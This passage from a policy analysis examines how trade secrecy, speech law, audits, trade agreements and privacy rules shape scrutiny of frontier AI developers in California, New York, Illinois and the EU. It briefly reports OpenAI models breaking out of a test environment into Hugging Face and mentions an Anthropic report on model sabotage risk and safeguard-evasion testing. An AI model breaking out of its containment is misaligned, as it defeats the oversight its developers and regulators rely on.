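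| The disclosures are not commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applies | Large, because the same reasoning could cover frameworks, test results and risk assessments |

A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California but not in New York or Illinois. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been more favorable to disclosure requirements. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), it said that requiring a business to give factual information about the terms of its services does not raise a controversy. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, so courts could uphold a safety rule in one state and block a nearly identical one in another.

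Lawsuits can also delay a rule without defeating it. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". So far, however, AB 2013 has stayed in force throughout xAI's case.

A safety law's purpose could help justify it but also expose it to stricter review. Preventing mass deaths is a far stronger reason for disclosure than helping someone choose a chatbot. xAI complains in its motion that AB 2013 does not make developers warn the public about dangers, and says test reports are more useful than facts about data. SB 53's requirements are much closer to what xAI says would be useful. But most of the people a pathogen might kill are not the developer's customers. The further a disclosure is from a purchase or investment, the easier it is to argue that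 it isn't commercial speech, and the more likely it is to face strict scrutiny.

Under strict scrutiny, a state would have to explain why no alternative that burdens speech less would work. In the climate case, the court suggested voluntary disclosure as an alternative. California has a good answer to that for AI, since its legislature found that voluntary safety reporting was inconsistent and often lacked detail. The court also suggested regulating emissions directly, which is harder to answer because California could similarly require particular tests or safeguards instead of making developers write about them. Developers might well find those requirements more burdensome, but they would compel less speech. A court could therefore strike down a disclosure law because the state could have regulated developers more strictly instead.

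### Publishing a secret or giving it to a regulator

Confidential reporting largely avoids the property problem. A trade secret keeps most of its value if the regulator who reads it protects it from competitors, and the taking in *Monsanto* would have come from disclosing the data or using it to help a rival. A takings claim is therefore much less likely to succeed against SB 53's requirement to submit confidential summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models than against a requirement to publish them.

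Confidentiality offers less protection against a speech claim. The Ninth Circuit found that AB 587 compelled speech even though companies sent their reports to California's Attorney General, but the state was also going to publish those reports. A requirement to report confidentially should be easier to defend, because the company does not have to say anything to the public. xAI's attempt to distinguish *Stolfi* depends on treating reports to the government differently from public disclosure. If the court accepts that distinction, xAI could win its case and leave confidential reporting requirements legally safer than public ones.

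The cost would fall on outside readers. Researchers, journalists and customers would have to trust a regulator to notice a weak test.

Sokhansanj calls SB 53's redaction clause a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a takings claim. Under *Monsanto*, however, the clause could also create a claim later, because by letting developers withhold trade secrets, California has given them a reason to expect secrecy, as Congress did for pesticide makers between 1972 and 1978. If the state later required full publication, developers could seek compensation for secrets they created while the clause was in force. Their claim would be weaker for secrets developed after the change, so a state that expects to need fuller disclosure has a reason to announce it early.

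## How does secrecy limit what auditors and regulators can examine?

A developer can rarely use trade secrecy to withhold information from a regulator entirely. The European Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, and Illinois will let a private auditor read whatever a developer has blacked out of its published documents. Secrecy has more effect on whom regulators and auditors can tell and whether anyone else can check their conclusions. The final laws in California and New York, however, require no audit.

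### What each kind of access can show

The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, tested an early version on biology students and did not repeat the test before release. An outside evaluator's level of access would determine what they could find out.

| Access | What an evaluator could learn | What would stay hidden | The developer's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, through an application programming interface (API) | Whether Heron helps a novice plan a virus, and whether known tricks defeat its safeguards | What Heron could do with its safeguards removed | Weak, because paying customers have almost the same access |
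| A version without safeguards, with its reasoning visible | How much harmful help Heron can give | Whether further training would bring out more | Moderate, because rivals could train on the reasoning |
| Weights | Whether further training reveals hidden abilities, and what happens inside the model as it answers | Which data and decisions produced those abilities | Strong, because anyone who copies the weights has the product |
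| Training data | Whether the filter removed the pathogen papers, and whether test questions slipped in | How the finished model behaves | Strong for the selection of data, which may also contain personal details |
| Source code | How the safeguards and the automated grading work | Whether staff used them as intended | Strong for new methods |
| Internal records | That the company tested only an early version, and who approved the release | Whether the test itself was any good | Mixed, because records contain unreleased plans and legal advice as well as embarrassing facts |

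Auditors need different kinds of access to find different problems, so more technical access doesn't always help. An auditor with a model's weights might study it for months without learning that the company skipped a test. The auditor could learn this in an afternoon by reading the minutes of the release meeting, but the minutes wouldn't show whether the tests were graded soundly.

Limited access also makes it easier for evaluators to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. If an evaluator gets a working plan for a virus through the API, that finding is valid even if she saw little else. But failing to get one doesn't show that the model is safe, because she may not have tried the right wording, or the model may have abilities that someone who stole the weights could unlock.

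### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it test the model if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts alerts it to systemic risk, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

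The Act mentions access through APIs and "source code" without much detail. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, specifies that access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and the ability to inspect and change its state during a conversation. The European Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Developers must not impose technical limits that "materially impede" the evaluation.

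The regulation also protects the Commission's secrets from developers. The Commission can require a developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluation, because the developer could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The regulation's list doesn't include training data. The list isn't exhaustive, but it concerns access to a model, so the Commission may have to request the data under Article 91 instead. That article works well for obtaining a description of a pathogen filter, but is less suited to searching trillions of words for test questions.

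Article 78's confidentiality rules require officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and to delete it when they no longer need it. The rules give developers no general right to refuse a request, but they do let developers argue that it asks for more than is necessary. A company could say that API access would answer the Commission's question, so handing over the weights would be excessive. The implementing regulation leaves room for the same argument because it requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

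Legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, may also limit what auditors and regulators can examine. Madden advises companies on this possible exception in *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has protected advice from independent lawyers but not from a company's own legal department. If the courts treat AI cases the same way, an outside lawyer's memo on Heron's risks could stay private, but a company could not protect its test results just by copying in its in-house lawyers.

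The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. They must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security, and developers can object to an expert who lacks independence. The Commission must consider any contracts between the expert and AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This guards against evaluators who favour the companies, but it may also count against the most experienced organisations, many of which gained their experience by testing models for those companies. The scientific panel can also ask for information, with "due regard" for trade secrets, according to SpringLex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*.

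### The report that outsiders see only in summary

The Commission also receives information without using these powers. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of systemic-risk models send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining the risks they assessed, the results and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The office gets this report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary. The Code calls for publishing one only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

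This arrangement is better than California's in one respect, because a regulator reads the secret parts, but outsiders cannot judge how well it reads them. If the AI Office missed the sentence about Heron's early version, an outside biologist who might have caught it would never see it.

The AI Office also prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and says will continue now that it has enforcement powers. Companies may be more candid in a private discussion than in reply to a formal demand. But such talks had not persuaded every company by March 2026, when an AI Office official said that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory training-data summary, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

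### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

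Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to Euractiv. On safety, the Commission asked:

- how developers protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The question about evaluators is especially useful because California's legislators removed a similar one from SB 53. The EU will now get some of the answers, but confidentially.

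*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv more specifically reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

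She did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they were among them. Article 78 protects trade secrets in the recipients' answers. So the public knows roughly what the Commission asked, but not who received the questions or how they answered.

An incident that July shows how confidential reporting can leave even lawmakers uninformed. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai (高, 2026). But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post, or if the Commission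 received it but did not pass it on.

### Illinois's private auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, risk summaries and redactions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

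The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The law doesn't mention weights, source code or the model itself. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about Heron's safeguards requires testing them, and the company could reply that its records are enough.

To protect secrets, the company can restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality terms. These precautions are sensible for a list of prompts that defeat Heron's safeguards, but applying them to all material could prevent an auditor from comparing thousands of test logs.

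The auditor's report must cover whether the company "substantially complied", any material deviations, the quality of its internal controls, and the methods and kinds of information used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years (DLA Piper, 2026).

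Suppose Heron's auditor discovers that the company tested only an early version. If the company's framework promised to test the final version, the auditor must report a deviation. If the framework didn't say which version the company would test, there may be no deviation to report, however important the fact is for safety. The auditor could still object that the company had no good reason to redact that fact. But the company edits the published report, and the Attorney General receives the same edited copy. Removing the objection would probably be unlawful, since that would protect no secret, but to catch the removal, an official would have to suspect that the objection had been there.

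It is also unclear who will do this work. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these are still developing for frontier AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

### How California and New York lost their audits

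The audit in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have given officials more than Illinois does. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), auditors would have seen unredacted materials, followed rules written by a state agency, and faced fines for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. The public would have received a redacted report, but the Attorney General could have asked for the full one. A committee had proposed starting the audits in 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, but the final bill moved the start to 2026.

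OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, but their opposition covered much more than audits. The veto removed the audits along with everything else.

California tried again to require audits in the summer of 2025, through SB 53. The governor's expert group had recommended outside assessments, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose a 2030 start to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement when they narrowed the bill that September.

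Sources disagree about when New York dropped its audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the requirement as part of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. Developers would have had to publish a redacted summary report and send one to the state's homeland security division. Cooley also attributes the removal to the March 2026 amendment. However, Hattingh's comparison of state bills from September 2025 found no audit requirement in New York's bill. The amendment seems the more likely point of removal because the two law firms agree and describe the requirement in detail.

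The date matters because there is good evidence of industry pressure during the negotiations over that amendment. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act, told the San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" and named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) had already warned in June that the bill would "squander" the state's lead in AI. The New York Law Journal (2025) also says technology companies persuaded the governor to soften the act.

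None of these accounts mentions an objection to auditors seeing trade secrets, so the expense of audits or the wish to match California's law could also explain the change.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires audits, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, had earlier proposed yearly audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). Perhaps developers' control over both the auditor's working conditions and the published report made the requirement easier to accept, though the voting record can't confirm that.

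### Source code and trade agreements

Trade agreements can restrict audits too. Since the 2010s, many have included clauses against forced disclosure of source code, because software companies feared that governments would demand the code and pass it to local competitors.

| Agreement | What it forbids | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, among Pacific countries and Britain | Requiring access to source code as a condition of import, sale or use | Covers only mass-market software, and not software for critical infrastructure |
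| USMCA, among the United States, Mexico and Canada | The same, and also access to algorithms "expressed in that source code" | A regulator or court can demand the code for a specific investigation or examination, if it guards against leaks |
| EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement | Requiring access to source code, whether or not as a condition of sale | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the public safety of users online |

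Consumer and digital rights groups argue that these clauses could stop governments from inspecting software before it harms anyone. The USMCA exception requires a "specific" investigation, so a routine check of every new model before sale might not qualify. It also refers to a "regulatory body" or a judicial authority, which doesn't include a private auditor like the one in Illinois. Supporters reply that regulators can still investigate, and that most audits test what software does without reading its code.

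The supporters are largely right about today's AI laws. The clauses protect only foreign companies, so the USMCA does not help OpenAI or Anthropic resist an American state's AI law. The EU–UK clause covers British-owned software, not the American models that European regulators worry about most. Weights may also fall outside the clauses, since they are numbers produced by training rather than code that a programmer wrote.

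The risk is greater for future rules. If Canada required every frontier developer to open its code to an approved private auditor before selling a model, an American company could ask its government to object under the USMCA. The EU–UK exception also has a gap, because it protects "users online" and the victims of a pathogen designed with AI may never have used the model. To protect those victims, regulators would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions for public security and health.

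The United States withdrew its support for such a clause in World Trade Organization talks in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate technology. The text negotiators settled on in 2024 left out source code.

### Examining a secret without publishing it

Several methods let an outsider examine secrets without disclosing them. The simplest is a contract that lists what the evaluator must keep secret and leaves her free to publish her conclusions. For example, she could report that Heron's grading method was unreliable without explaining how it works. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 included a narrower protection, banning contracts that stop outside risk assessors from reporting serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General. Illinois's audit clause lets developers impose confidentiality terms and contains no such protection.

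The terms of an auditor's contract can matter as much as its access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. This revealed more than API testing could have, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers, and the company's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

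Governments have obtained deep access through voluntary agreements. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given Britain's AI Security Institute unpublished details of its safeguards, versions of its models with protections removed, and the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities. It is reasonable to keep the details of an unfixed flaw private, but because the agreement was voluntary, OpenAI chose what to share and could have shared less.

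Secure rooms suit material that a company refuses to release. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, representatives of the writers suing OpenAI could inspect training data on a computer with no internet connection. Such a room works for reading, but AI evaluation often requires large amounts of computing power and specialised tools. A secure computing enclave, a protected part of a computer system that even its operator cannot easily inspect, addresses this problem. The developer loads the model weights, the evaluator loads her tests, and only the agreed results come out, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Both still have to trust the hardware, and the evaluator needs a way to verify that the developer loaded the right model.

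Cryptography can help with that last problem. A developer can run Heron's weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, but the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights. If Heron's developer had to publish fingerprints for the version it tested and the version it released, anyone could see that the two versions differed, which is the fact the company most wanted to hide. Publishing them would cost almost nothing. The company could lie about a fingerprint, so an auditor would need to check at least one against the model that customers use.

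A similar method could check for test questions in the training data. The developer would fingerprint every document, sort the fingerprints and commit to the list by publishing a single hash of it. To show that a question was absent, the developer would reveal the two neighbouring fingerprints on either side of where the question's fingerprint would be. The evaluator would learn nothing else about the data. But this method detects only exact copies of whole documents, so it would miss a paraphrase or a question inside a longer page. The developer might also have left documents off the list.

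Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting a developer prove that a hidden model produced a certain score on a test without revealing the weights. They take far more computing than running the model normally, which makes them hard to use on the largest models. They also prove only that the calculation was correct, so a proof that Heron scored 31 percent would not show that the test measured anything useful.

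Some questions need human judgment, such as whether a company's argument about risk is convincing. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR reviewed the report, including text blacked out in the public version. METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning.

A reviewer in that position can tell the public whether the missing passages change the conclusion, which nobody can do for a redaction under SB 53. Anthropic selected METR as the reviewer and supplied most of the evidence, so METR could judge the argument better than the facts behind it. The Commission can demand access to the model and check the facts itself, but it has no duty to tell the public what a developer left out of its summary.

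## When does privacy law help safety scrutiny, and when does it block it?

Privacy law helps safety scrutiny when a regulator uses it to make a developer explain its data and testing. It hinders scrutiny when an outsider needs records about real people, such as their ethnicity or chatbot conversations. Companies also cite privacy when they refuse requests that the law would allow.

### What Canadian regulators learned about ChatGPT

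Privacy groups supported California's AB 2013, but a privacy regulator can question the company and so learn more than it could from a published summary. This matters for facts that no test of the model can uncover. For example, Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether the people in its training data consented.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating OpenAI in April 2023 after a complaint, and the authorities in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined a month later. They relied on general privacy laws rather than an AI law. They interviewed OpenAI employees, obtained results from the company's internal evaluations of its privacy protections and tested ChatGPT in a government laboratory.

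The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that more than 99 percent of the data in the main training stage of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was publicly accessible, and less than 1 percent was licensed. OpenAI's California summary gives no such proportions. The regulators also learned that OpenAI now uses a tool to mask names and other identifying details in its training data. OpenAI's EU summaries reveal less than this about its safety filter.

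Until recently, OpenAI had not assessed whether ChatGPT's statements about people were accurate, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. A safety researcher would want to know this before a model's release, but the regulators published their findings three years after opening their investigation, by which time OpenAI had retired the models.

OpenAI also refused to let the regulators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational concerns, so the figures on training data come from the company itself. The regulators were investigating matters such as consent, accuracy and deletion, so they had no reason to ask about papers on making pathogens.

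OpenAI promised to publish more about its training sources and to send the regulators quarterly reports until it meets its commitments. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta still concluded that training models on scraped personal data broke their consent rules. Findings like these could make developers less willing to describe their data, much as copyright lawsuits do.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

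To check whether a hiring tool rejects ethnic minorities more often than other applicants, an auditor needs some information about applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR forbids using "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and gender are not special categories, so a company can't cite this ban as a reason not to check whether its tool treats women worse.

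*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the GDPR contained no EU-wide exception for detecting bias. Article 10(5) of the AI Act created one, but *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the Act's fairness rules, stresses that it applied only to high-risk systems. Only the provider of such a system could use it, not an employer that had bought a hiring tool or the developer of a general-purpose model.

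In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider exception as part of the Digital Omnibus. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the wider exception in principle but called for tighter limits. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions. Legislators replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

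| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model | Same as the proposal |
| How great the need must be | "Strictly necessary" | "Necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, "necessary and proportionate" for others | "Strictly necessary" for everyone |
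| Which biases count outside providers' high-risk duties | Not covered | Not spelled out | Those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination |

The final text adopts both limits that the privacy authorities asked for. This is good evidence of their influence, although legislators might have kept "strictly necessary" anyway, since it was already the law.

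The change makes more testing lawful. The developer of a general-purpose model may now use ethnicity data to look for serious bias, though Article 4a expressly does not require it to.

Article 4a could also prevent outside auditors from accessing the data. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies that use the exception must ensure that sensitive data is not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Article 10(5) contained the same restriction, but the restriction now affects many more companies. Article 4a doesn't say whether an auditor hired by the company counts as another party.

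This clause covers only the sensitive data itself, so it doesn't rule out an independent bias audit altogether, though a company might claim that it does. An auditor can still read the company's methods and results, or send the hiring tool invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. She can also recruit volunteers who explicitly consent to her use of data about their ethnicity, because the GDPR has a separate exception for consent.

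Auditors can also use group statistics to test an algorithm for bias without knowing any individual's background. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used an algorithm to decide which students to investigate for improper claims. The algorithm considered only students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home, but it gave high risk scores disproportionately to students with a non-European migration background. In 2023 the non-profit Algorithm Audit showed this disparity using group totals from the national statistics office. The government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

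In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) then tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without those totals. Their software starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which treatment varies most. It then uses separate data to check whether the worst-treated group differs from everyone else by more than chance would explain. That group contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents.

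The result matches the known discrimination, but it is less impressive than it sounds because the software mostly identified the criteria the algorithm had used. Only the official totals linked those criteria to migration background, so official statistics are the better remedy where they exist. A company testing a chatbot on anonymous users usually has no such totals.

### Studying what platforms show people

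Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory wanted to know how political advertisers chose their targets, so in 2020 they asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop that October and disabled their accounts in August 2021.

Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented. It also said it was acting in line with the privacy programme required by a 2019 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order. The researchers replied that the volunteers had consented and that the other names belonged to advertisers, whose ads were public.

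Facebook soon acknowledged that the order hadn't forced it to disable the accounts. Two days after the shutdown, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, noted that admission in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. He added that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

The company had some reason to be cautious, because the order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested data on millions of people who never installed it. But the Ad Observatory had no regulator it could appeal to for access.

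Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) now lets researchers in the EU request internal data from very large platforms and search engines, meaning those that at least 10 percent of the EU population use each month. The data must help them study a systemic risk, such as a threat to elections, public security, public health or children (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The coordinator decides the technical, legal and organisational terms of access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*.

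A platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that either it doesn't have the data or access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator is supposed to protect users' privacy through the terms of access, so privacy is not a separate ground for objecting, and a company in Facebook's position could no longer settle the matter by citing it.

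The process has been slow so far. By 19 May 2026, seven months after it opened, coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). No researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

Disagreement over what counts as data could cause further delay. The DSA doesn't define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take it to mean ready-made sets of anonymised totals. These totals would show how often a chatbot discusses suicide with teenagers, but a researcher would have to read a conversation to find out how it became dangerous.

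That question now concerns AI developers directly, because on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first chatbot on the list. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. A researcher could then ask for records of how ChatGPT responds to people seeking help with weapons. OpenAI might argue that the designation covers only conversations in which ChatGPT searches the web.

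### Keeping conversations or deleting them

A developer that discovers an attack needs old conversations to find out how the attacker got past its safeguards. Suppose that in January someone used several accounts to get Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, to help plan a virus, and then deleted the chats. If the company erases deleted chats after 30 days and doesn't learn of the plan until March, it will have lost the evidence.

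Users have good reasons to want their conversations deleted, since they tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, but it sets no fixed number of days. The 30-day limit on keeping deleted ChatGPT conversations is OpenAI's own policy.

A copyright case temporarily overrode that policy. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, because The New York Times and other news organisations wanted to search for evidence that OpenAI had copied their articles. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and most business customers who used the API. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and customers whose contracts promised that OpenAI would store nothing.

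OpenAI appealed, saying that the order conflicted with its privacy promises and industry norms. But in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company did not claim that the order was illegal. On whether the order violated the GDPR, it said that it had to follow the law and that the newspaper's demand did "not align with our privacy standards".

The order ended through an agreement between the parties. OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It still had to preserve output from certain agreed accounts and keep the conversations it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain.

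In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a different set of conversations, 20 million logs randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI again objected on privacy grounds, but Wang found that it had not shown how users would be at risk, given that those details were removed and a protective order restricted use of the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A district judge upheld the decision in January 2026, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

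None of this storage was meant to help safety investigators. OpenAI restricted access to the conversations it saved under the first order and said it could use them only to meet legal obligations. Its ordinary policy is more useful for safety because it lets the company keep deleted chats for "legal or security reasons". OpenAI could therefore keep a suspicious conversation about a pathogen without breaking its promise to users.

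Zero-retention contracts are a harder problem because OpenAI never stores those customers' prompts or the model's answers. It can monitor misuse only as it happens, and investigators cannot read the conversations later. These contracts are a commercial choice, so a safety law could require providers to store conversations that a misuse monitor has flagged.

### Sharing data without exposing people

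Pseudonymisation replaces names and account numbers with codes. It is simple, but people often identify themselves in what they write. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user, Thelma Arnold, from searches that included her town and surname.

A few ordinary details in a chat log can be enough to identify the user. Suppose a log shows that the user is a teacher with a certain illness who lives in a town of 20,000 people. If 1 resident in 50 is a teacher and 1 in 1,000 has the illness, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of teachers with the illness in the town is 20,000 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 0.4. A neighbour who knows a teacher with that illness has probably identified the user.

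Random samples also tend to miss rare events. If one conversation in a million involved a serious attempt to make a pathogen, a sample of 20 million would contain about 20 of them. If the rate were one in 100 million, the sample would have an 82 percent chance of containing none. The sample in the Times case probably also lacks most conversations that users had deleted, and someone planning an attack would have a strong reason to delete theirs.

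Publishing only totals protects people better, but comparing two totals can still expose someone. If a school's count of pupils who asked a chatbot about self-harm falls from 14 to 13 after one pupil leaves, anyone who knows who left can infer that this pupil had asked. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total. Adding or removing one person can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection.

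When ε is 0.1, a standard differential privacy method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a count of users. That hardly affects a count of 50,000 people who asked about medicines. But it makes a count of three people who asked about nerve agents meaningless, even though those three may matter most for safety.

An investigator looking for rare cases therefore has to read actual conversations. On-site analysis lets vetted researchers do this in a secure room like those used for training data, which reduces the risk of a leak. But they still see private conversations, and they have to trust that whoever prepared the data left nothing out.

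Fixed retention periods determine whether any records remain to be examined. A developer could delete most conversations after 30 days but keep for two years any that its misuse monitor flags. This would protect most users' privacy, but the record of an attack that the monitor missed would also be deleted after 30 days. Stored conversations can also be used for purposes other than safety. For example, because of a lawsuit over newspaper articles, chats that ChatGPT users had deleted were kept on file. A law that requires longer storage for safety should therefore specify who may open the logs and whether parties to unrelated lawsuits can demand them.

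## Does joining safety rules to other causes help or harm them?

Joining safety rules to another cause seems to help most when the allies only have to stop a proposal. In July 2025 musicians and child-safety campaigners helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws that would have blocked safety laws too. Britain's plan to combine AI safety and copyright in one bill has produced no law, though there are other explanations. In the EU, a code with separate chapters let xAI accept the safety commitments while rejecting those on copyright.

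### The case for and against allies

A legislator with no opinion on catastrophic risk may vote for a safety bill because it also protects songwriters in her district. Few voters follow arguments about model evaluations, but many know Elton John, who has campaigned for copyright protection. Creative workers also have unions, trade bodies and a grievance that is easy to explain.

Suppose a safety bill has 46 supporters in a chamber of 100. Adding a copyright clause wins over 8 members and drives away 3, so the bill passes with 51 votes. If the clause drives away 6 instead, the bill fails with 48. Even in the first case, the 8 new supporters can threaten to leave, and they may accept weaker audits for developers in exchange for a stronger copyright clause.

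Bundling can also delay safety rules. If legislators cannot agree on copyright, a safety rule in the same bill has to wait, even if few people object to it.

### Britain's copyright fight and its missing AI bill

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. According to The Guardian, ministers first planned a short bill that would have made companies submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing. They then delayed it to align with the Trump administration and avoid deterring AI companies.

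Copyright reached Parliament sooner, through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mainly reformed data protection law. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, led an effort to make AI companies disclose which copyright works they had trained on. The privacy regulator would have enforced the duty, according to BCLP's *Getting the balance right?* (2025).

The Lords agreed to one version, Amendment 49B, on 12 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. More than 400 musicians, writers and artists, including Elton John and Kazuo Ishiguro, signed a letter supporting Kidron, Screen Daily reported. But the elected House of Commons kept rejecting the amendments and sending the bill back.

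By 4 June the dispute over a copyright amendment threatened the whole bill. Under Parliament's rules, a bill normally falls if each House insists on its position and neither offers an alternative. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), the minister warned peers that they could lose new offences for intimate deepfakes and a data-preservation process to support bereaved parents. The government could also have saved these online-safety measures by accepting the amendment.

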